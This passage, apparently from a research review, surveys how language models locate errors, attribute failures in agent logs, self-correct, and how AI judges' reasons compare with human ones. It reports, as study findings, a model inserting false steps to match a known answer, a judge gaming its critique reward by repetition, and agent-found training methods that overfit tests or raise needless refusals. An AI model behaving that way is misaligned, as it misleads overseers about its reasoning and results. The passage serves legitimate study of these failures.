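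| Model | Objected to some step | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | at least 82% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | at least 76% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | at least 72% | 46% |

GPT-5.5 flagged a problem in most of the faulty solutions but located it correctly in fewer than half of those. Some of its success at detection may come from rejecting steps often. It rejected a sound step in 42 percent of the faulty solutions, and a model that often does this will flag many faulty solutions by chance.

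Models often fail to locate an error even when they have a correct solution to compare against. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave models wrong solutions from two datasets and asked for the first wrong step, so the models didn't have to detect that something was wrong. On school-level problems, GPT-4o found the step 54.5 percent of the time without the reference solution and 63.6 percent with it. On harder problems, the reference raised its accuracy only from 39.3 to 43.7 percent. Random guessing would have scored about 18 percent on the school-level problems and 10 percent on the harder ones.

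A reference solution helps less than expected because it may use a different method from the student's. For the £80 item, it might be only "80 × 1.25 × 0.8 = 80", which has no line matching "it goes up 5 percent". Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible. This helped most models, and raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 39.5 to 47.9 percent on the harder problems. A model's ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to its ability to find the student's error.

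These were all older models, and there seem to be no 2026 results from tests that give the model the reference. The ProcessBench scores suggest that current models would do considerably better, but locating an error may still be harder than solving the problem. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) found that a tutor built on GPT-5 beat one built on GPT-4 at both tasks, but that finding the faulty step remained much harder than solving the problem.

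### Finding the decisive step in a team of agents

A failed run by a team of AI agents can be far longer than a math solution, and several agents may have made mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had experts label the decisive error in 184 such runs, and asked GPT-4o to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. They tried three ways of having the model read the log: all at once, one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the mistake. The table averages their results over two kinds of agent team, with and without the right answer to the task.

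| Way of reading the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log at once was the best method for identifying the agent at fault, but it was less accurate than guessing at finding the step where the error occurred. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the step. Reasoning models available at the time, o1 and DeepSeek R1, were not consistently better.

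The diagnoses were more useful when combined across runs. For the one hand-designed team, all three methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures. A developer could have used the diagnoses to decide which agent to improve first, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

Accuracy has since improved. According to Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, the best published methods now find the step in 52 percent of runs by automatically designed teams and 28 percent of runs by the hand-designed team. The best results in the original study were 25.5 and 8.8 percent. Some newer methods use models trained for the task. One of these, AgenTracer, is a small model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 2,500 labeled failures (*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, 2026).

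Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because always naming the last step, without reading the run, can score well. For the hand-designed team, this guess is right 12 percent of the time, which beats the original study's best method. Naagarajan and Streif also built their own collection of failed runs, in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline or a shop. In three of its five sets, the same guess was right 67 to 96 percent of the time.

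This happens because many failures have no decisive wrong step. An agent may hand a customer over to a human without making the refund they asked for, even though none of its actions made the refund impossible. In such cases the researchers label the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. They replayed 596 failures and found that only 66 contained an action after which the task could no longer succeed.

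A model can therefore score badly because it uses a different definition of "decisive" from the one behind the labels. One AI judge agreed with the labels in 41 percent of runs in one set and 5 percent in another. After the researchers told it to name the point where the agent gave up, agreement rose to 85 percent in the first set and 31 percent in the second.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that models looked bad at this task largely because earlier tests allowed only one cause per failure, when several are often plausible. Naagarajan and Streif give some support for this, reporting that 81 percent of another set of 143 agent logs contained more than one labeled error. The paper's argument makes the 14 percent figure a poor measure of what models can diagnose, but *DCFA* (2026) still describes existing methods as getting worse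 on long logs.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) explains that an AI judge reading the log can only estimate whether a step was decisive, meaning that correcting it would have saved the run. Confirming this requires replaying the run with the step corrected.

Detection can also work without localization. Naagarajan and Streif recorded an agent's internal activity (the numbers inside the model as it chooses each action) and measured how far it strayed from the pattern in successful runs. This measure separated failed runs from successful ones with an ROC area of 0.79. An AI judge that read the transcripts called 99 percent of the runs failures, and its confidence was no better than chance at ranking them. But the internal measure was poor at finding the labeled step, and in those same three sets it did much worse than always choosing the last step.

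Even when the measure is used as an alarm, a person has to check the runs it flags. If 5 percent of runs fail and the measure wrongly flags 10 percent of the good ones, only a quarter of the flagged runs are failures.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models that were better at judging individual steps also tended to be better at judging whether a whole run succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 were among the best at both. But some models that were equally good at judging outcomes differed clearly in how well they judged steps.

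### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

Researchers test explanations much less often than locations, since a program can check a step number but not a written explanation. *ASCon* (2026) has models choose the reason for a failure from a list of types. The MR-Ben benchmark asks models to find, explain and correct each error, but *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) used it to score only the location. The high ProcessBench scores are for locating errors, so they don't show that models can explain them.

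Even a correct explanation may have played no part in the model's verdict. A judge could reject the £84 solution because it had calculated £80 itself, and only then look for a mistake and correctly write that the discount applies to the raised price.

Srivatsa and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B-Math rewrote a student's solution, it often left the student's error in place and added false steps later so that the result matched the reference answer. In one example, it could solve the same step correctly when working alone. If a model can fit its steps to an answer it has already seen, it may also be able to fit its explanation to a verdict.

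Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. Extended thinking raised GPT-5.5's ProcessBench score from 72.7 to 80.1 and that of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 59.4 to 76.0. The extra reasoning clearly affected many verdicts, but it could have done so by helping the models solve the problems. The gains therefore don't show that the fault a model named at the end determined its verdict.

A better test is to change the supposed reason and see whether the verdict changes. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test for a model's own answers, which checks whether changing key parts of its reasoning changes the answer. For a judge, we could change the solution. Suppose a second student correctly applies the discount to £100 but calculates 20 percent of £100 as £16, and so also gets £84. If the judge again writes that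 the discount should apply to the raised price, it is probably associating that mistake with the answer £84 instead of reading the steps. We could also show it the solution from the student who reached £80 because the price "came back down". If the judge accepts this solution, it is probably relying on the final answer.

How much this matters depends on the use. A student who learns that the discount applies to the raised price can correct the work, however the judge arrived at the explanation. But a developer using the judge on thousands of new solutions needs to know what its verdicts depend on. A judge that only compares final answers will approve faulty reasoning whenever the answer is right. On ProcessBench's hardest problems, about half of the solutions with right answers contained faulty reasoning.

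## Experiments on what AI models need in order to correct themselves

A model revising an answer may be given no information about whether the answer is wrong, or it may be told that the answer is wrong, where the error is, or why it is an error. Researchers have tested all four situations, though seldom in one experiment. Many of the models in these studies are now far out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons within each study still show which information helped models correct their answers.

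### Revising without any outside information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested intrinsic self-correction, the hardest case, by having models review and revise their own answers. The researchers also ran a version used in earlier studies that had reported large gains. In that version, they checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the model got it right.

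| Model and questions | First answer right | After two unaided revisions | When revision stops at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Unaided revision lowered accuracy in every row. GPT-3.5 did worst on the common-sense questions, which are multiple choice. The wrong options are often related to the question, so asking the model to look for problems may have been enough to push it toward one of them. After one revision, Llama 2's accuracy in school math ranged from 43.5 to 58.0 percent depending on the wording of the request, always below the 62.0 percent of its first answers.

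The last column shows why the earlier attempts succeeded. Revision stops once the answer is right, so the model never changes a right answer and tries again only when it is wrong. On the common-sense questions, a model can benefit from this just by guessing. Each question has five options, so a model that guesses twice among the remaining four would fix half of its errors on average. For GPT-3.5 that would give an accuracy of about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent it reached. Guessing helps much less in school math, where GPT-3.5 still fixed about a third of its errors.

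Other apparent gains came from giving the model more attempts or better instructions. Three copies of ChatGPT that criticized one another's solutions scored 83.0 percent on school math after producing nine answers, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. An earlier study of a writing task had put important instructions only in the request for feedback. When researchers moved them into the original request, the first drafts scored 81.8 percent and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

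Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research on self-correction in 2024 and found no study in which a model had improved its answers to general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. Self-correction did work when the model received reliable feedback from outside, had been trained on a large scale to correct itself, or was given a task unusually well suited to self-correction.

### Knowing that a program fails its tests

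Programming is a good setting for studying reliable outside feedback because tests can show that a program is wrong. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, run it against tests, explain any failure and repair the program. They compared this with using the same number of attempts to write new programs from scratch.

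GPT-4's own explanations helped only a little. When it wrote ten programs and then repaired each failure once, its success rate on a set of programming problems was 5 percent higher than with the same number of fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each failure, its success rate was 3 percent lower than with fresh programs. Writing more initial programs helped more than trying more repairs, probably because it made it more likely that one of the initial programs was nearly right.

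When repairing a program, the model had an advantage because it saw an error message or an input that produced the wrong output, which it did not use when writing a new program. The small difference despite this advantage means either that the model explained the failures poorly or that explanations don't help much with repair. Olausson and colleagues tested this by supplying better explanations. A study of reasoning problems shows how well a model can do without any explanations.

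### Knowing where the mistake is

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They built a dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 model. The solutions cover five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution. These annotators had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.

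In one example, the model has to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It compares the first letters correctly, then works out that "phone" comes before "ponderosa". In the fourth step, it puts the list back together but leaves out "hypochlorite".

The models of the time were poor at finding such mistakes. GPT-4 did best, but it named the right step, or correctly said there was no mistake, in only 53 percent of cases. PaLM 2 reached 25 percent at most. Asking about each step separately made the models better at finding real mistakes but also more likely to report mistakes in sound solutions, since each question is another chance for a false alarm.

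Tyen and colleagues then supplied the true location and used a method they call backtracking:

1. The model writes a solution, choosing the most probable wording at each point.
2. The researchers look up the first wrong step. If there isn't one, they leave the solution alone.
3. They delete that step and everything after it, and have the model write the step again with some randomness.
4. If the new step is the same as the old one, they use a different version, from up to eight tries.
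5. The model completes the solution from the new step, again choosing the most probable wording.

In the sorting example, the model would see its first three steps and write a new fourth one. It isn't told what the mistake was, or even that it made one. As a comparison, the researchers applied the same method at a randomly chosen step.

| Puzzle | Average number of steps | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location |
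|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Giving the location of the mistake without explaining it was therefore enough to fix between a fifth and two-fifths of the wrong answers. Some of that came from trying again, because a random restart can hit the right step by luck, especially in a short solution, and a restart before the mistake gives the model another chance at everything that follows. If we subtract the results of random restarts, the true location accounts for about 40 to 70 percent of the gain, with the largest share in the longest solutions.

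Tyen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the main obstacle to self-correction is finding mistakes, not fixing them. For every kind of puzzle, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was told exactly where the mistake was. The model had only one restart and may have made a new mistake later on, or it may have needed to know what was wrong with the step. The experiment never gave the model an explanation along with the location, so it can't show how much an explanation would have helped.

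Backtracking also made up to 11 percent of the right answers wrong, because some of them contained a faulty step and replacing it led to a different answer. Tyen and colleagues therefore calculate that backtracking would raise accuracy at tracking objects to 68.6 percent if it started at 50 percent, but lower it to 92.8 percent if it started at 99 percent.

In simulations, backtracking gained more than it lost on most of the puzzles once the location of the mistake was right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. A small model that the researchers trained to find mistakes was right only 6 to 38 percent of the time. If the same threshold applies to current models, some, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, pass it in school math, but GPT-5.5 would have fallen short on harder science and logic problems.

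### Knowing why a program fails

To test the value of a good explanation, Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 faulty programs written by GPT-4, and collected two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each of the programmers' explanations and 25 from each of its own.

When GPT-4 used its own explanations, 33.3 percent of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6 percent when it used explanations from human programmers. On the hardest problems, the figures were 3.7 and 14.7 percent. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7. Some of the programmers' explanations also expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did.

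This is good evidence that an accurate explanation helps more than an inaccurate one, but it is less clear how much of the benefit came from knowing the cause. Only two of the human explanations contained code that GPT-4 could have copied, but many went beyond a diagnosis and suggested a change. The experiment also didn't test what GPT-4 could do if it were told only which line was faulty.

Nearly half of the repairs failed even with human explanations, 73 of which looked correct. GPT-4 evidently could not make some of the repairs even with a sound explanation of the fault. In these problems, fixing a fault was therefore difficult in itself, and more so than Tyen and colleagues' puzzles suggest.

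### Training on written feedback instead of a score

Developers can also use written feedback in training. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) builds on the observation that models often correct a wrong answer after receiving a critique. Its method trains the model to give the improved answer on its first attempt, without a critique.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use a related method that doesn't require a second attempt. The model writes an answer and receives feedback. The same model, now given the feedback, recalculates how probable each word of its answer should have been. Training then moves the model's original probabilities toward the recalculated ones. In one example, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." This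 feedback is about the function's result, but it changes the model's probabilities mainly where the code sets the upper limit.

The usual alternative, called GRPO, uses only a score. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same credit or blame. If all the answers fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing.

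Hübotter and colleagues compared the two methods on 131 competitive programming problems with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. Its accuracy rose from 27.9 percent to 41.2 percent with scores alone and to 48.8 percent with written feedback. With written feedback, the model reached 41.2 percent after writing only a quarter as many answers. Part of the advantage came from assigning credit word by word. But when they averaged the credit over each whole answer, written feedback still beat scores alone, so the content of the feedback must have helped too.

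They also varied the content, in slightly shorter training runs:

| Feedback in view | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Test results and error messages | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from the model's other attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

The feedback that Hübotter and colleagues describe as showing what went wrong does so only partly. A typical message reports a division by zero on line 73 and the input that led to it, but leaves the model to work out why the program divided by zero. On its own, such feedback did no better than the score. It was valuable when combined with a correct solution, which shows what should have happened but not what went wrong.

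Another of their experiments used no written feedback from outside. On science questions and tasks that use software tools, the model received only a right-or-wrong verdict on each of its answers. The method then used a right answer as the feedback on a wrong one. Average accuracy reached 70.2 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for ordinary training on the verdicts. Ordinary training therefore missed some of what the model could learn from the verdicts, much as the engineers' fault detectors threw away useful measurements.

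The advantage of written feedback is clearest on problems a model almost never solves, because the model has no successes to learn from. On programming questions where Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 percent chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, the model found solutions in about a third as many attempts when it was trained on feedback from each failure as when it just tried again.

The method depends on the model's ability to interpret the feedback. It helped the smallest Qwen3 model only slightly, and an older 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with scores alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses in methods of this kind. They don't guarantee that each update improves the model, and because they judge one word at a time, they can miss the delayed consequences of an early decision. If a program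 crashes on line 73 because of a bad plan at the start, such a method might correct line 73 and leave the plan unchanged.

### Learning to self-correct from right and wrong alone

Models can nevertheless learn to correct themselves without any explanation. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models using a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, receives a standard request to fix any errors, and answers again. During training, the only feedback is whether each answer is right. After training, the model gets no feedback and must judge for itself whether to change its answer. The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition-style math problems.

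| Share of all problems | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answer repaired | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answer broken | 15.8% | 1.4% |

In math, revision used to lower the model's score by 11.2 points and now raises it by 4.4. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement comes from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points come from correcting more wrong answers. The model mainly learned here when to leave its work alone, which is closer to better detection than to better diagnosis. In programming, Gemini 1.0 Pro improved mostly by repairing more wrong programs. The share of problems on which it did so rose from 7.9 to 15.2 percent, while the share on which it broke a right one fell only from 4.9 to 3.0 percent.

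Rewarding right answers wasn't enough by itself to teach a model to correct itself. When Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's first and second answers both improved, but it stopped changing its answer between attempts. A model can improve its first answer on the second attempt, or give the best possible answer at once and then repeat it. Both strategies score equally well on the training problems, so the reward didn't favor either one. Preference labels leave the same kind of ambiguity when accuracy and length always go together.

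The researchers removed the ambiguity by training in two stages. They first trained the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written, so that there were still errors to fix. Then they trained both answers, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for making a right answer wrong. Without the first stage, the gain from revision was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and without the bonus it was 2.6. The model didn't need an explanation of its errors, but its developers had to work out why the simpler training had failed.

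### Missing one's own errors

A model may also have the knowledge to fix an error and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model will usually object if a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but if the researcher inserts "The answer is 3" into the model's own answer and lets it continue, the model may end the answer there without correcting it.

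Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's).

A model that recovers from 80 percent of the user's errors and 28 percent of its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average blind spot for 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 percent.

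Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. DeepSeek-V3 recovered in 90 percent of cases, up from 57 percent, compared with 91 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. At most, "Wait" hints that there may be an error, without indicating where it is or what caused it.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces the difference to training data, since the typical example in ordinary training sets contains no words like "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Almost none of the examples were about math, yet the model improved on math problems, so it had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new facts. Reasoning models learn much of this habit from being rewarded for correct final answers, which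 supports the case that feedback only on whether an answer is right can be enough.

The effect is probably much smaller in everyday use. Tsui took errors that the models had made naturally and failed to correct, and showed them to the models as the user's errors. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, and may not have known how to fix the rest. The main test also contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure whether "Wait" leads models to abandon right ones.

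There seem to be no published results from this test for the strongest models of late 2026. The test requires inserting text into a model's answer, which most companies don't let researchers do. The results for reasoning models suggest that current models correct many errors before the user sees an answer, but those results don't show how many errors remain.

### AI researchers that reduce alignment failures

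AI systems have also started to correct other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up teams of AI agents, run by Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions), and giving in to jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safety training).

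Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour and receive the model's scores on three to five tests. The agent never saw the test questions or the model's answers. The overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents didn't know about, and methods chosen from among the leaders also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For the seven failures on which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't test it, whereas the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. However, the models' scores for following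 instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

Each proposal had to include a written explanation of why the failure occurs, which the agent couldn't change after seeing the results. This helps show whether the methods rested on a diagnosis or on search. According to the winning proposal for deception, the model knows the truth but abandons it under pressure. The method therefore trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. It closed 82 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

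The best human proposal gave the same diagnosis, so the agents did not discover it themselves. The proposal cited causal evidence for it from an experiment on the same model, in which researchers copied internal activity from a prompt without pressure into a prompt with pressure. This raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49 to 86 percent. Published explanations may have helped the agents in general. On sycophancy, agents without internet access closed 29.4 percent of the gap with a prepared literature review and 20.7 percent without it, but these were single runs and the difference could be due to chance.

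But the winning method was chosen by score. Nobody checked whether an agent's account of the cause was true, so a method with a false account could have come first. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea and its diagnosis to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues did investigate why the methods for reducing sycophancy worked, by restricting what the agents could try. With basic training on examples, agents closed at most 4.5 percent of the gap, even when they could build any examples they liked. Allowing one additional training technique raised this to 18.7 percent, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4 percent. These results show which part of the treatment helped, but not why the model was sycophantic. The agents' work is best described as a search that started from plausible diagnoses, most of them borrowed, and selected among them by score.

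The results of such a search depend on what it measures. When a team tried to make a model resist hidden instructions and saw the model's score on only one test, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test. On two related tests it closed 2 percent and −12 percent, so on one of them the model got worse. Teams working on jailbreaks with one test each had the same problem, and many of their highest-scoring methods made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers rejected these methods because they had anticipated this and were measuring refusals separately.

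This required people to know what could go wrong and how to measure it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks whose results are hard to check, so automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. On such tasks, a search could select a method that scores well but doesn't work.

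## Comparing AI judges' reasons with human reasons

The AI agents that reduced other models' alignment failures had to explain each failure, but nobody checked whether their explanations were true. Researchers can partly check the reasons given by AI judges that compare two responses, because some of the people who label preferences also write down their reasons. Two teams at Alibaba compared the human reasons with those given by general-purpose models and by generative reward models, which write out reasons before giving a verdict. Both teams used HelpSteer3, a collection of expert comparisons covering general conversation, programming, science and several languages.

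### Right choices with flawed critiques

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge picks the response people preferred but gives a flawed critique. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. A person preferred answer A because answer B wrongly blamed the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. The judge also picked A, but wrote that both answers were factually correct and that A was better organized.

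Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26.1 percent of its verdicts that agreed with people's, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.6 percent, and RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in 44.2 percent. But on math problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. All three judges date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

The math result seems to conflict with ProcessBench, where about half of the solutions that reached the right answer to the hardest problems contained a faulty step. But those problems were Olympiad-level, and experts searched the solutions for any error. Wang, Wang and colleagues used easier competition problems and had a model compare each solution with a reference.

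They explain the difference between the two tasks by the number of possible answers. A math problem has so many that a model seldom hits the right one by luck, whereas a choice between two responses is easy to guess. Suppose a judge finds the real fault in 60 of 100 pairs and tosses a coin for the other 40. It will be right 80 times, and 20 of those 80 right verdicts will be lucky. More generally, if such a judge has accuracy a, the lucky share of its right verdicts is

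(1 − a) / a.

The table compares this prediction with the measured shares, using each judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Picked the preferred response | Predicted share of right verdicts that are lucky | Measured share of right verdicts with a flawed critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 22% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24% | 33.6% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 65.0% | 54% | 44.2% |

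Luck could therefore account for most of the flawed critiques. Claude's flawed critiques were more common than the coin-toss model predicts, perhaps because Claude relied on surface features that usually accompany a good response. Such a judge is right more often than a coin toss, but for the wrong reasons. RM-R1's were less common than predicted, so some of its wrong verdicts probably came from consistent mistakes rather than guesses.

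A judge's critique counted as flawed in these percentages if Gemini 2.5 Pro found that it matched the person's critique poorly. To test this kind of comparison, the researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. Gemini agreed with 45 of the labels when it compared the main points of the two critiques. When it couldn't see the person's critique, it agreed with only 36, and the smaller GPT-5-mini agreed with 24, no better than chance. Models are evidently much better at recognizing a good explanation when they can compare it with a human one.

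The method can still be unfair to a judge that finds a real fault the person didn't mention. It may also have overrated Gemini, which graded its own critiques.

### Rewarding critiques that match people's

The same team then trained judges on the critiques as well as the verdicts. For each pair of responses, the judge's reward is

- −1 if its output is in an invalid format
- 0 if it picks the wrong response
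- 1 + λM if it picks the right response.

M is 1 if the judge's critique matches the person's well enough and 0 otherwise. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus for a matching critique. A right verdict still earns 1 if the critique doesn't match.

To decide whether the judge's critique matches the person's, a model extracts the main points from each. The similarity is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the judge's points that match the person's and r is the share of the person's points that the judge also makes. The critiques match if the similarity exceeds 0.5. Suppose a person made two points and the judge made three. If one of them matches, the similarity is 0.4 and the judge gets no bonus. If two match, it is 0.8 and the judge gets the bonus. The researchers first tried rewarding r alone, but the judge learned to list as many criticisms as possible.

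Across seven tests, a 7-billion-parameter judge trained this way picked the better response 63.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 percent for the same model trained on verdicts alone. The paper gives the first average as 64.8 percent, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists.

This small gain made a larger difference when the judges chose among several programs. A model wrote up to eight programs for each problem, and the judge picked one in a knockout tournament. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct.

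| Programs to choose from | Judge trained on verdicts | Judge trained on verdicts and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no choice) | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

The judge trained on verdicts did slightly worse as the number of candidate programs grew, even though a larger set is more likely to include a correct one. A larger set also contains more incorrect programs that look good, and this judge apparently couldn't tell them from correct ones. In math, both judges did better with more candidates, and the difference between them was under two percentage points.

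The critiques also became more useful for correcting programs. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise programs using only each judge's critiques. After revision, 87.2 percent of the programs were correct with critiques from the judge trained on both signals, compared with 82.3 percent with critiques from the judge trained only on verdicts. The verdict-only judge relied more on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the judge trained on both signals more often wrote "incorrect" or "unrelated" and used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge.

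Finally, the researchers used each judge's verdicts to train a language model. The model whose judge had learned from critiques won 52.3 percent of head-to-head comparisons and lost 39.4 percent. Four AI models decided these comparisons, and the margin ranged from about 5 to 23 percentage points among them.

Human critiques are expensive to collect, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had them. For the rest, the team trained a second model to predict whether a person's critique would have matched the judge's. They kept retraining it as the judge changed, because a fixed version became less accurate. In a smaller experiment where half the pairs had human critiques, rewarding the judge's critiques only on that half worked worse than ignoring critiques.

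A judge rewarded for giving good reasons can also learn to exploit that reward. In long training runs, judges kept repeating the same criticism, which raised their critique scores while their verdicts got worse. The researchers had to add a check for repetition to the instructions for the model that compared critiques.

### Measuring how many human reasons a judge recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a more detailed measure, rationale consistency, which is the share of people's stated reasons that a judge's reasons also cover. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 break the written feedback on each pair into specific points, dropping vague remarks such as "better overall". They kept only pairs with three to seven points. The judge lists five reasons and gives a verdict. A second model then rates, from 0 to 1, how fully each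 of the judge's reasons covers each human reason.

Each of the judge's reasons can count toward only one human reason, and the pairing that gives the highest total counts. Suppose a person rejected an email because it lacked a date and sounded stiff. A judge that wrote one catch-all reason, "it leaves things out and reads badly", could otherwise claim credit for both points. Under the one-to-one rule, even a precise sentence covering both faults earns credit for only one. The score for a pair is

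total rating of the matched reasons ÷ number of human reasons,

and a judge's rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

One pair in the study consists of responses to a user who wanted ads for "Tips", a product for relieving stress by playing a game in advance, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A gave slogans with hashtags. Response B gave three labeled options under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters. People preferred B and made four points:

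- Response A leaves out the product's name.
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- Response A goes over the limit.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, chose B. The reported reasons for o3-mini's choice were that B mentions the character limit, uses emoji and labels its options clearly, none of which matched the four human reasons. o3 gave three of the four human reasons: A breaks the character limit, A never names the product, and B omits playing in advance.

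o3-mini's first reason shows how a right verdict can depend on an unreliable cue. It gave B credit for stating the limit, without checking the length of either response. The first slogan in A has 119 characters, or 95 without its hashtags. If o3-mini really was relying on the heading, a response that promised to stay under 100 characters and then ran to 150 would probably have fooled it. Researchers can test this by editing the response and seeing whether the verdict changes.

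### What a score of 0.4 means

Even the best of the 19 models recovered only about 40 percent of people's reasons. Models with higher outcome accuracy generally had higher rationale consistency, but there were large exceptions. o3-mini agreed with people's verdicts about as often as o3 did, yet its rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower rationale consistency than Gemini 3 Pro, despite similar accuracy.

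These differences don't seem to depend much on the model that compares the reasons, since two models gave almost identical scores. The ranking of judges was also similar on 207 pairs of creative writing that other people annotated, with a correlation of 0.85.

The score measures only how many of the human reasons a judge recovers. The best judges miss 60 percent of them, but that doesn't mean 60 percent of their explanation is wrong, because a valid reason that no person gave earns nothing. A person might also score well below 1 on this test, since the lists of human reasons can combine feedback from several people. In one example, about whether Margaret Thatcher hypnotized her ministers, three people's comments produced a list of three points, but no one person had made more than two of them. The researchers don't report how many of one person's reasons another person would recover, so we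 can't tell how close the best judges are to human performance.

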